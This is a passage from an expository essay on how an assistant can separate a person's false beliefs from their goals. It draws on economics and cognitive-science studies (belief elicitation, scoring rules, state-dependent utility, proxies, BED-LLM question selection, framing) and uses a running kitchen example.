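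Employers offered Americans less than Indians, and women less than men. Americans and Indians had done equally well, while women had done worse than men by much more than the gap in offers. If the employers had known this, their offers would imply that they disliked Americans and also men, even though they offered men more. But when the researchers asked employers what they believed, the employers wrongly expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and women to do only slightly worse than men. These beliefs explained most of what had looked like a preference for Indians.

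The researchers then told the employers the true average scores for each group and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The offers moved significantly in the direction that corrected the mistakes. Bohren and colleagues also reviewed 105 economics papers that test for discrimination and found that only about 7% examined whether the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate.

A change in behavior after a message doesn't prove that the message's content caused it. In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023) warn about experimenter demand effects, in which participants guess what the researcher wants and do it. The employers in Bohren and colleagues' study had money at stake, which makes this less likely. Ana has little to lose, and may take any remark about the kitchen as a hint that she is at the wrong drawer.

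The assistant can check for this by varying both whether it tells her a fact and whether the fact is relevant. The irrelevant fact might be that the spoons are in the dishwasher, and the relevant one that the tea is on the right. The irrelevant fact should come first, since Ana can't unlearn where the tea is. These are the probabilities that she reaches left, assuming that she doesn't see inside a drawer between tests:

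| Ana | Before irrelevant fact | After irrelevant fact | Before relevant fact | After relevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, mistaken, believes the assistant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Wants coffee, knows where it is | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wants tea, mistaken, ignores the assistant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wants coffee, takes any remark as a hint to switch | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

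Without the irrelevant fact, the assistant would mistake the coffee drinker who takes hints for a tea drinker who had been wrong about the drawers. Even with the full design, the assistant can't tell a coffee drinker who knows the kitchen from a mistaken tea drinker who ignores the assistant. To distinguish them, it can open both drawers and let Ana look, as in query A, but it still couldn't tell a habit from a goal.

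### When people find out for themselves

People also learn things as they move around, which gives an observer who knows what they could see at each point a natural version of the test. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, examined how observers make such inferences. In their animated scenes, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot.

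In the key scene, the student walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and turns back to the Korean one. Until he turns back, he could be hoping for either Lebanese or Mexican food. After he does, observers conclude that he likes Mexican best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck where the Lebanese one was, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

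Baker and colleagues made 78 scenes by varying the trucks present, the buildings, the starting point and the path. They analysed the 73 in which the student's path made sense for a rational person. Sixteen participants rated on a 7-point scale how much the student liked each truck and how strongly he had initially believed that each possible truck, or none, was in the far spot.

The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian model. It starts with a grid of possible desires and beliefs, works out what the student can see from each position, and updates each candidate belief accordingly. It then scores each step with the softmax rule, counting a small cost for walking. They also tested versions in which the student always knew where the trucks were or in which walking cost nothing, and a simple rule that linked the direction of movement to the ratings through ten fitted weights. The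 correlations with people's average ratings were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rule based on movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving false beliefs out of the model made its estimates of desires worse too, because it had to explain the detour in some other way. The movement rule matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, so those ratings alone are weak evidence for Bayesian reasoning. The 0.91 fit for desires comes mostly from differences between seven types of scene, such as "checks the far spot and turns back". Within a type, the model's predictions were almost unrelated to the desire ratings.

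In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food a walker preferred but couldn't see where the three carts were, or whether the two the walker liked most were open. They had to work this out from the walker's path. In one scene the walker looks north, then west, and returns north. Most people concluded that the favourite cart was in the west but closed, and that the second choice was in the north. The full model correlated with their ratings at 0.91, and the three simpler ones at between 0.46 and 0.63. The movement rule did much worse here, so this experiment is better evidence that people reason about what the walker saw.

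As in the maze studies, these correlations measure only agreement with human observers. The results also suggest how an assistant might design a scene. Observers could rank all three trucks only when the student checked the far spot and then made a choice. When he went straight to the near truck, or found the far spot empty, they couldn't tell how he ranked the other two.

### Two amounts of information

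In the food-truck scenes, the observer knows what the student sees, but a bank may know only that a loan officer has read an applicant's credit report, not what it said or what she concluded from it. She may also value the same prize differently depending on whether the loan is repaid, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. It makes beliefs hard to infer from choices, including bets, as Tsakas notes in *Belief identification by proxy* (2025).

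Lu (2019) proves in *Bayesian Identification* that an analyst can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two information treatments, if one is strictly more informative. One treatment is enough if the analyst knows the signal structure, meaning how likely each signal is in each state. Loan approval is one of Lu's applications, and a case with two states, repayment and default, shows why the theorem works.

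Let $q$ be the probability the officer gives to repayment. Let $g$ be how much each dollar of bonus matters to her if the applicant repays, and $c$ how much each dollar of penalty matters if the applicant defaults. With a bonus of $G$ and a penalty of $L$, she approves the loan when

$$r = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{g}{c} > \frac{L}{G}.$$

The bank can measure $r$ by varying the bonus and penalty, but it can't measure the two factors of $r$ separately. Suppose Ben thinks that 50% of applicants repay, and cares equally about gains and losses. Carla thinks that 80% repay, but cares four times as much about losses as about gains. Both have $r = 1$, so without a credit report they make the same decisions.

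Now both officers read reports that are good for 80% of the applicants who will repay and 20% of those who won't. By Bayes' rule, a good report multiplies the odds of repayment by 4, and a bad one divides them by 4. For both officers, $r$ is therefore 4 after a good report and 1/4 after a bad one. But Ben expects 50% of reports to be good, while Carla expects 68%. If each is right about their own applicants and the bank knows how accurate the reports are, one treatment is enough for the bank to tell Ben from Carla by how often each value of $r$ occurs.

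If the bank doesn't know how accurate the reports are, it needs to compare the officer's $r$ with and without a report. Suppose $r = 1$ without a report, and $r = 4$ or $r = 1/4$ equally often with one. If the officer cares four times as much about losses as about gains, the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 without a report and 0.94 or 0.5 with one. The last two average 0.72, but a Bayesian's probabilities after hearing the evidence must average to the probability before it, so a Bayesian officer can't be weighing losses this way. If the officer weighs gains and losses equally, the probabilities are 0.5 without a report and 0.8 or 0.2 with one, which average 0.5 as required.

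Any other wrong guess about $g/c$ fails in the same way. It makes the probabilities the bank infers a nonlinear function of the officer's actual beliefs, so spreading those beliefs further apart shifts the average of the inferred probabilities. If both treatments were equally informative, the distortion would be the same in both and the bank wouldn't notice it. The bank can check that the reports are informative without reading them, because *Random Choice and Private Information* shows that better-informed people make more varied choices. Here, $r$ goes from having one value to having two.

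### When the person's starting belief is wrong

The loan calculation assumes that good reports arrive as often as the officer expects. Suppose instead that Carla is too optimistic, and only 50% of her applicants repay. Half of her reports are now good, so the bank sees $r = 4$ and $r = 1/4$ equally often, as it would with Ben. It wrongly concludes both that she knows the true repayment rate and that she cares equally about gains and losses. In this example, the comparison always gives the true repayment rate as the officer's belief, so the bank counts any mistake she makes about it as part of her tastes. Bohren and colleagues warn of the same error in studies that assume employers' beliefs are accurate.

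More credit reports wouldn't help, because each one multiplies Ben's and Carla's odds by the same amount. The bank has to replace Carla's belief about the repayment rate with one it knows. If it tells both officers that 50% of applicants repay, and they believe it, Ben's $r$ stays at 1 and Carla's falls to 1/4. The bank now knows that she cares four times as much about losses. It can also work out from her earlier $r$ of 1 that she used to expect 80% to repay. Bohren and colleagues did something similar when they gave employers the true average scores.

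An assistant should therefore give the person facts that settle the question rather than clues that only make one answer more likely. It learns more about Ana by telling her "The tea is on the right" than by telling her "I think I saw the tea on the right", provided she believes it.

### When the person doesn't update as expected

The assistant can expect to learn much less from telling Ana something if she may not believe it. With the three explanations equally likely, showing her the drawers had an expected information gain of 0.48 bits. If the assistant instead tells her where the tea is, and thinks that a mistaken Ana is as likely to ignore the message as to believe it, the expected gain falls to 0.14 bits. If the assistant repeats the message and she keeps going left, the probability that she is mistaken falls from a third towards 20% but never below it, because a mistaken Ana who ignores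 the assistant would also keep going left.

Some people also resist a fact because of what they want. Bohren and colleagues point out that an employer may hold a false belief about a group because they dislike that group, and suggest that such an employer is unlikely to change their offers after seeing the true averages. So if a person's behaviour doesn't change after they are shown a fact, the reason could be a goal, distrust of the information, or a belief that serves the goal.

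The assistant can measure trust separately with a task whose goal is known. It might ask Ana for a spoon, mention that the spoons have moved, and see whether she goes to the new place. It can rule out misreading by asking her to repeat where the tea is, since "on the right" may depend on which way she is facing.

People may also believe a message but update on it incorrectly. *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* (Salonia, 2025) cites evidence that people accept good news about their looks or intelligence more readily than bad news. Suppose Ben treats credit reports this way. A good report correctly multiplies his odds that an applicant will repay by 4, but a bad one only halves them when it should quarter them. If half of his applicants repay, the bank sees $r = 1$ without reports, and 4 and 1/2 equally often with them. The only Bayesian explanation that fits is that he expected 83%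 to repay and cares five times as much about losses as about gains, when in fact he expected 50% and cares about both equally.

The data from the two treatments wouldn't reveal this mistake. A third treatment, such as two reports per applicant, would usually give a different answer from the second and so expose the bad updating. Lu's approach depends on Bayes' rule, and so does *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni, 2008), which uses it to derive a unique prior from plans people make in advance for each piece of information they might receive.

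Information can also change what people want. The abstract of Lu's 2016 UC Irvine talk, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, states the assumption that signals change beliefs but not tastes. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) models people whose beliefs and tastes can both change. For example, a patient who reads about a drug's side effect may start to dread that effect. If she then refuses the drug, her refusal doesn't show that she had underestimated the risk.

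Finally, some people would rather not know. Salonia cites studies of at-risk patients who avoid medical tests and investors who avoid information when they expect a bad market. The assistant can't run the test on someone who won't listen, but the refusal is evidence that they don't use information only to make better choices. Someone who did would have no reason to turn down a free and relevant fact.

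Salonia proposes an experiment in which a participant decides how much money to transfer to a stranger without knowing what share of it the stranger will receive. She can choose to learn the share, and can commit beforehand to a transfer for each possible share. If she does both, Salonia concludes that the participant wants the information but expects to distort it once she has it.

### When to measure the old belief

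The assistant has to find out what Ana believes before correcting her, just as the prize question had to come before she looked in the drawers. Her belief is worth finding out when it would help predict other mistakes. For example, if she thinks the tea is on the left because her last kitchen was arranged that way, she is probably wrong about the sugar too.

If the assistant's only goal is to help her find the tea this morning, it can skip the measurement and tell her where the tea is. It should also warn her immediately when a mistake would be dangerous, such as when she reaches for the wrong bottle of pills, because preventing the mistake matters far more than the evidence it loses by warning her.

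Measuring first has its own drawback, because asking Ana where the tea is may make her stop and think, or go and look. With many people, researchers can avoid this by telling a random half where the tea is and observing everyone once. Suppose 90% of the uninformed group go left, and 50% of the informed group do, a difference of 40 percentage points. If people accidentally go the opposite way from the one they intend 10% of the time, the information lowers a mistaken person's chance of going left from 90% to 10%, or by 80 points. It therefore changed what half of the informed group were trying to do, since $0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5$. However, this doesn't show which people were mistaken, and an assistant with one user has no second group.

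### Withholding facts and telling lies

Whenever the assistant measures first, it withholds a fact for a while. Ana loses a few seconds if she opens the wrong drawer, and she would probably agree to this if the assistant asked in advance. The assistant could go further and plant a false belief to see how she responds.

In a kitchen, the assistant doesn't need to lie. To find out what Ana does when she thinks the tea is in the left drawer, it can put the tea there and tell her. To find out what she does when she is 70% sure, it can use a random draw to put the tea there with probability 0.7, and tell her the odds but not the result. An honest assistant can create any belief about the drawers this way, and if Ana trusts it, she will act just as she would after a successful lie.

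Lying to a person could teach the assistant something extra only when it can't change the fact in question, such as whether a medicine is safe. A false belief could also do the most harm in these cases. The assistant could instead ask the person what she would do if the medicine were unsafe, though she may not answer accurately.

Lies also make later queries less useful. If Ana catches the assistant in a lie and then ignores half of what it says, the next message about the tea yields 0.14 bits instead of 0.48. In assistance games, an assistant may also have reasons to keep its observations from the person. In the kitchen, it can repair some of the damage by opening the drawers and letting Ana look.

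## Asking about beliefs with bets, proxies and words

An honest assistant can also ask Ana what she believes. The small prize for naming the drawer with the tea was one way to ask, but her answer shows only which drawer she thinks is more likely. She would say "left" whether she was 55% or 99% sure. A bet can show how sure she is. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the tea is on the left. If Ana will pay at most 70 cents for it, she is 70% sure the tea is there, provided she judges gambles by their average payout.

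### Paying for an honest probability

A *scoring rule* gets the same number from a single answer. Ana reports a probability $r$ that the tea is on the left, the assistant opens the drawer, and she earns more the closer her report was to what they find. Under the quadratic rule, she earns $1-(1-r)^2$ dollars if the tea is there and $1-r^2$ dollars if it isn't. If she really believes that the probability is $p$, her expected earnings are

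$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-r^2].$$

The slope of this expression in $r$ is $2(p-r)$, so her expected earnings are highest when she reports $p$. If she is 70% sure, reporting 0.7 earns her 79 cents on average, while reporting 0.5 or 0.9 earns her 75. Economists call a scoring rule *proper* if an honest report has the highest expected payment.

Someone who dislikes risk will move their report towards 50%, because that makes the two payments more equal. Some rules therefore reward reports with chances of winning a fixed prize instead of with money, so that an honest report is best for anyone who prefers winning to losing.

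### When the prize is worth more in one state

Tickets and scoring rules also assume that the prize is worth the same to the person whichever state turns out to be true. This is reasonable for a few cents and two drawers. But suppose the assistant wants to know whether Ana thinks there is any tea left in the house, and pays her in biscuits. If a biscuit is worth $w_1$ to her when there is tea and $w_0$ when there isn't, her best report under the quadratic rule satisfies

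$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w_1}{w_0}.$$

If the assistant rewards her with biscuits for accurate forecasts, and a biscuit is worth three times as much to her with tea, she will report a 67% chance of tea when she believes it is 40%. The assistant can avoid this by rewarding her with something she values equally with or without tea.

Sometimes the value of every prize depends on the outcome being bet on. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example that the statistician Leonard Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann discussed by letter. An illness has left a man paralysed, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering. Each dollar would be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered, because they could spend it together.

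An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. The most she will pay for it is $10,000. A woman who thought recovery 90% likely, and for whom money was worth the same either way, would have exactly the same limit:

| | Believes 10%, money worth 81 times more if he recovers | Believes 90%, money worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × worth of a dollar, if he recovers | 0.1 × 81 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
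| Probability × worth of a dollar, if he doesn't | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Weight of losing the $10,000 premium (in thousands) | 8.1 × 10 = 81 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Weight of gaining $90,000 after the premium | 0.9 × 90 = 81 | 0.1 × 90 = 9 |

The quadratic rule doesn't separate them either. The wife's odds of recovery are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 81 gives 9 to 1, so she reports 90%.

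No other bet on his recovery would do better, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a person gives to state $s$, and let $u_s(x)$ be the value to them of receiving $x$ in that state. To this person, a bet that pays $f(s)$ in each state is worth

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u_s(f(s)).$$

Any other belief $\mu'$ that gives every state positive probability fits the same choices if the utilities are changed to $u'_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\mu'(s)}\,u_s$. Then $\mu'(s)\,u'_s(f(s)) = \mu(s)\,u_s(f(s))$ in every state, so every bet $f$ has the same expected utility as before, and a person with $\mu'$ and $u'$ would choose the same bet from every menu. Choices depend only on the product of probability and utility, so the two women are observationally equivalent relative to all bets on his recovery.

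This problem arises when an extra dollar is worth more to the wife in one state than in the other, not merely because she prefers one state. She would be much happier if her husband recovered, but no bet changes that part of her happiness, so it doesn't affect which bet she prefers. Similarly, a financial analyst who secretly owns a stock may give distorted forecasts of its price, because she will be poorer if it falls and may then value the prize money more.

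Savage recognised the problem but told Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along." The problem doesn't matter for predicting which insurance the wife will buy, because both explanations imply the same purchases. But Tsakas imagines that the husband's employer relies on her opinion and will extend his contract only if recovery is more than 80% likely. If the employer infers her beliefs directly from her bets, it will extend the contract even though she thinks he has only a 10% chance of recovery.

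Suppose the wife agrees with a leading specialist that the chance of recovery is 10%, but reports 90% because of how the scoring rule pays her. A psychologist who compares the two numbers could make a similar mistake and conclude that she is deceiving herself.

### Asking about something she has no stake in

Some earlier methods assume that utility has an upper limit and use enormous stakes, which is too expensive unless the bets are hypothetical. Tsakas instead asks the wife about a *proxy*, a different uncertainty that is related to her husband's recovery but doesn't affect what money is worth to her once she knows whether he has recovered.

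Suppose the husband joins a trial of a new drug, and the wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting a placebo. The questioner asks her how likely it is that he got the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't, but never how likely he is to recover. A scoring rule pays her for one of the two answers, depending on whether he recovers.

Say that she answers 0.25 for recovery and 0.5625 for no recovery. Let $q$ be the probability she gives to recovery while she doesn't know which treatment he got. Weighted by $q$ and $1-q$, her answers have to average to the 50% chance of a placebo that she already knows:

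$$0.25\,q + 0.5625\,(1-q) = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{0.0625}{0.3125} = 0.2.$$

She therefore gives "placebo and recovery" a probability of $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. The other combinations follow in the same way:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Drug | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If he got the placebo, the probability of recovery is $0.05/0.50 = 0.10$. A placebo doesn't affect his illness, so this is also the probability of recovery she believed he had before anyone mentioned a trial.

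The method works because each payment depends on the treatment within a single state. If he recovers, a dollar is worth 81 to her whether he got the drug or the placebo. The 81 multiplies both possible payments, so it doesn't affect which report is best. Once the questioner knows her belief is 10%, it can also work out the 81 from the insurance.

Her answers also show how much she trusts the drug. Here she thinks it raises his chance of recovery from 10% to 30%. The published version of Tsakas's paper uses answers of 0.20 and 0.60, which also give 10% for the placebo but 40% for the drug.

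### When she does have a stake in the proxy

The method requires that, once she knows whether he has recovered, money is worth the same to her whichever treatment he got. Side effects can break this condition. Suppose the drug leaves patients who recover in need of expensive physiotherapy, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to the wife if he recovers on the drug as if he recovers on the placebo. Her true belief about the placebo, given recovery, is still 0.25. But the scoring rule now draws a report of

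$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 2 \times 0.75} = 0.14.$$

The questioner doesn't know about the physiotherapy, so they calculate $q = 0.15$ and conclude that she gives him a 4% chance without the drug. She actually gives him 10%, but her answers contain no sign of the error.

If the side effect doubled the value of money whether or not he recovered, she would report 0.14 and 0.39. Both are below 0.5, so no weighted average of them could equal the announced 50%, and the questioner would know that something was wrong. The questioner can therefore detect some violations from her answers but not others.

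Three further conditions have to hold:

- She must believe the announced 50%.
- She must think that the placebo leaves his chances unchanged, which is safest if he doesn't know he is in a trial.
- She must expect the drug to make some difference, because otherwise she would answer 0.5 to both questions and every value of $q$ would fit.

The questioner can test only the last of these from her choices, and even that test works only if she has no stake in the treatment itself. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. The questioner still has to assume something about what she values, but it can look for a proxy that makes the assumption believable.

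There may be no drug trial to use, so Tsakas also describes a proxy that a questioner can build. The questioner collects predictions from several doctors and puts a green ball in an urn for each "recovers" and a red ball for each "stays paralysed". It then adds meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draws one ball from the urn. Suppose the ball is green. The questioner tells the wife what share of the green balls are meaningless, then asks how likely this ball is to be meaningless if her husband recovers, and if he doesn't. A meaningless ball takes the place of the placebo, and the arithmetic is the same. The questioner shouldn't say how many meaningless balls it added, because the wife could then work out how many doctors predicted recovery and change her mind.

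Unlike Lu's theorem, which needs many repeated choices, this works for events that happen only once and for facts that are already settled, such as whether there is tea in the cupboard. However, people must reason backwards to a treatment from an outcome that may never happen. Tsakas proves the result but doesn't test it on people, and lists this reasoning among the practical difficulties, along with complicated payment rules and people who don't update as Bayes' rule requires.

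### Identifiable but poorly estimated

The wife's answers also have to be precise. Suppose she thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovery only from 10% to 12%. Her exact answers would be 0.455 and 0.506, from which the questioner could recover the 10%. If she rounded them to the nearest percentage point, the questioner would get 15% instead, and if she rounded them to the nearest five points, the questioner would get zero. With the stronger drug, which raises his chance to 30%, rounding to the nearest five points gives 8%.

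Her belief is identifiable in both cases, because perfect answers would determine it. But imperfect answers about the weak drug barely narrow it down, so the questioner can't estimate it well from them. The same problem arose with the coffee pot that works 99% of the time.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures this gap for a popular way of separating beliefs from utilities. In the simulations, a chooser follows the softmax rule. For some options, the chooser forms probabilities from the option's features, and the observer has to infer those probabilities. These choices depend on both beliefs and utilities, so the observer's error about one can largely cancel an error about the other.

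The remedy is to add lotteries with stated probabilities. If the person accepts those probabilities, their choices depend only on their utilities and how consistently they choose, not on their private beliefs. Helzner proves that unlimited choices among sufficiently varied lotteries determine both the utilities and the consistency.

Helzner ran 100 simulations with three possible outcomes to see how much an observer would learn from a realistic number of choices. Each simulation compared 50 choices without stated probabilities to a mix of 25 such choices and 25 choices among lotteries, which were varied enough for the proof to apply. Including the lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by about 0.8% and did not detectably change the error in the estimates.

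Much of the reason is that a noisy choice carries little information. Helzner puts the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, so the only unknown utility is that of the middle outcome. The median chooser in the simulations has a softmax parameter $\beta$ of 1, and picks the best outcome over the worst only 73% of the time. One choice then adds at most $\beta^2/4$ to the precision (the inverse of the squared standard error). After 25 choices, the lotteries alone give a standard error of at least

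$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{25 \times 0.25}} = 0.4$$

on a scale that is only 1 unit long. Guessing 0.5 without any data would be about as good. For a more consistent chooser, with $\beta = 5$, the standard error could fall to 0.08.

Helzner did not optimise the lotteries, and suggests that a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a 50/50 gamble between the best and worst outcomes would reveal more. Amin and Singh use this comparison to halve the range of possible values for a reward. It would help with people who choose consistently, but by the calculation above, 25 choices by the median chooser could not reveal much with any lottery.

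An observer who is unsure about the utilities should therefore gather more choices or find a way to make them less noisy. If a quantity isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't help. Both situations occur in Helzner's paper. In the simulations, the rule that turns features into beliefs has 10 free numbers, and the options allow up to 14 independent comparisons of expected utility. These are enough to identify the beliefs, but the estimates are poor. In an application to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older language models, the rule has at least 64 free numbers and the options allow only 29 comparisons, so no number of repeated choices between the same options could determine the models' beliefs.

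### Letting a language model choose the questions

Bets and proxies take time to explain, and someone has to find out what happened before paying, so an assistant will usually just ask in ordinary language. Plain questions also avoid the problem with the wife's bets, because with no prize at stake, it can't matter in which outcome a prize would be worth more to her. But nothing rewards accuracy either, and she may say 90% because she hopes it's true.

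Language models can write good single questions but often fail to adapt the next one to what they have heard. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tackle this by having a language model propose questions while a separate calculation picks the one with the highest expected information gain. The program repeats these steps:

1. The model suggests a varied list of hypotheses about the unknown, such as the person someone has in mind in a game of 20 Questions.
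2. It checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. The program drops those that fit badly and gives the rest equal probability.
3. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question and each hypothesis, the model estimates the probability of every answer. The program uses these to calculate the information gain.
5. The program asks the best question and adds the answer to the history.

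The calculation is the same as for Ana's drawers. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate it for a game in which the answers so far have established that the person is male and was born in the 20th century:

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the truth were known | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
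| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was he born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Uncertainty sampling would rank the question about metal second, even though knowing who the person was would barely help the program predict the answer.

The filtering in step 2 matters because language models don't reliably take earlier answers into account. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, a 2024 model, regularly suggested hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too soon, and both problems grew as the conversation got longer. A language model's joint probabilities can also differ depending on whether it guesses the person or the answer first. The program always starts from the hypotheses, so it doesn't have to reconcile the two.

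In 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with simply prompting the same model to ask questions. It more than doubled the rate in over half of the setups and never lowered it. It also improved film recommendations, including when the model imperfectly predicted the preferences of the person answering. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, builds on the same score.

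These tests did not require the program to separate false beliefs from goals. In 20 Questions the unknown is a fact, and in the film task it is a taste. The method has no hypothesis in which the person answering is mistaken, so a false belief can lead it to the wrong conclusion. One of the candidates in the example above is Hugh Laurie, an English actor. A player who knows him only as the American doctor in the television series *House* would say that he isn't European. The program would then probably drop him from the list and ask only about the other candidates.

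The mathematics allows the unknown to be a combination of goal, belief and planner. For Ana, the hypotheses would be H1, H2 and H3, and the model would have to estimate what she would say under each. This requires predicting how a mistaken person talks, and GPT-4V's failures with mistaken people suggest that this can be hard for a language model. The program also shouldn't give the three hypotheses equal probability, because equal probabilities would favour tea from the start.

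### What do you want, what do you expect, and what if?

An assistant that considers whether a person has false beliefs needs questions that can reveal them. Three useful ones are "What do you want?", "What do you expect to happen?" and "Would you still do it if X were false?", where X is something the person may believe.

When Ana reaches for the left drawer, the assistant can ask which drink she wants, what she expects to find in the drawer, and whether she would still open it if there were no tea inside. The likeliest answers are:

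| | Wants | Expects to find | Would still open it without tea inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: wants tea, mistaken | "tea" | "tea" | "no" |
| H2: wants coffee | "coffee" | "coffee" | "yes" |
| H3: wants tea, habit | "tea" | "coffee" | "no" |

If the three explanations are equally likely and 10% of answers are wrong, each question gives 0.48 bits of information on average. If the assistant first asks what she wants and she says "tea", asking what she expects to find then gives 0.53 bits on average. The what-if question gives only 0.12, because it divides the three explanations the same way as the question she just answered.

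This ranking doesn't hold for everyone. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to add memory to a server. She may want the server to stop crashing and wrongly believe that a lack of memory is the cause. Or she may need the memory for a larger job next month. If the assistant asks what she wants, she will say "more memory" either way. People often name a means when asked for their goal, and their choice of means depends on what they believe. If the assistant asks what she expects to happen, she will say either that the crashes will stop or that the new job will fit.

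Both questions together may not be enough to tell Mononen's drivers apart. One driver doesn't wear a seat belt because he thinks careful people don't crash. Another thinks so too, but leaves the belt off because it is uncomfortable. Both want a safe and comfortable journey, and both expect to get home without an accident. They differ only on the what-if question of whether they would wear the belt if careful drivers crashed as often as reckless ones. The first driver says yes and the second says no.

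The table shows how much each question is worth when the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely explanations, again with 10% wrong answers:

| Explanations to separate | "What do you want?" | "What do you expect?" | "Would you still, if...?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: tea and mistaken, or coffee | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ana: tea and mistaken, or tea and habit | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
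| Ana: coffee, or tea and habit | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Manager: stop the crashes, or fit a larger job | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Driver: false sense of safety, or discomfort | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

An assistant that asks only about wants would get no information in three of the five cases. A program that treats "more memory" as the manager's goal might ask how much she needs and what she can spend. She could answer both questions clearly, so they would score well for distinguishing hypotheses about which memory to buy, but neither would reveal that memory isn't the problem.

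To ask a what-if question, the assistant has to guess the belief X, and the question can hint at whether X is true. If someone asks Ana whether she would still open the drawer if it had no tea in it, she may well conclude that it has none. The assistant should first ask what she expects to find there, though even that question may disturb a habit.

People can also be wrong about what they would do. If Ana reaches left out of habit and opens a drawer with no tea in it, she will still sincerely say that she wouldn't open such a drawer. Answers are behaviour too, and the same biases and limits of reasoning affect them as affect her other actions, so whether the general impossibility result for planners and rewards also applies to answers is a separate question.

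The assistant can check some what-if answers by making the situation real. It can show Ana that the left drawer holds only coffee and watch what she does the next morning. If she opens the drawer again, after saying that she wanted tea and wouldn't open it if there were none inside, then probably neither her goal nor her belief explains why she opens it.

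## Separating biases from preferences

Ana may want tea, know that it is in the right drawer, and still open the left one out of habit. To find out what she wants, the assistant can change how it presents her options without changing the options themselves. Economists call a feature of the presentation a *frame* if it affects what people choose but not what is good for them. Examples are the order of a menu, the wording of a question, or which option people get if they do nothing (the default). The season isn't a frame, because someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer may really want different things (Goldin and Reck, 2018, *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*).

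In Ana's kitchen, the frame is which drink the left drawer holds. The assistant swaps the drinks while she watches, as in query B. If she takes tea both before and after the swap, the drawer didn't affect her choice. If she opens the left drawer both times, she gets coffee once and tea once, although she had the same two drinks to choose from. One of those choices was probably a mistake, but the assistant can't tell which one from these two choices.

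The unfamiliar kitchen with glass-fronted drawers would settle the question because she has no habit there. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) notes that the problem is easy when such a neutral frame exists. Often there isn't one, since a menu has to list the drinks in some order and an organ-donation system needs some default.

### Two ways to read a menu

Without a neutral frame, the assistant needs a model of how frames cause mistakes. In Benkert and Netzer's framework, a person has a true ranking of the options, $\succ$, and a frame $f$ turns it into the ranking they act on, $d(\succ, f)$. The observer knows the rule $d$. The observer can learn the whole ranking the person acts on under each frame by making different options unavailable, and then keep only the candidate true rankings that would have produced it.

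Suppose Ana prefers tea, then coffee, then cocoa, then water. A café prints two drinks on the front of its menu and two on the back, and she turns the menu over only if the café has run out of both drinks on the front. The assistant knows that she reads menus this way, but doesn't know her ranking. It tries two menus:

| Front of the menu | Ranking Ana acts on | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|
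| Coffee, cocoa | Coffee, cocoa, tea, water | She prefers coffee to cocoa, and tea to water |
| Coffee, water | Coffee, water, tea, cocoa | She prefers coffee to water, and tea to cocoa |

Of the 24 possible rankings, six fit the first menu and four fit both. All four put tea and coffee in the top two places, so the café should print those on the front. It's still unclear which of the two Ana likes better, but she will choose correctly between them when both are on the front. Benkert and Netzer prove that two menus are enough to find the best menu in this model, unless the front holds exactly half of the drinks and that half is an odd number, in which case it takes three.

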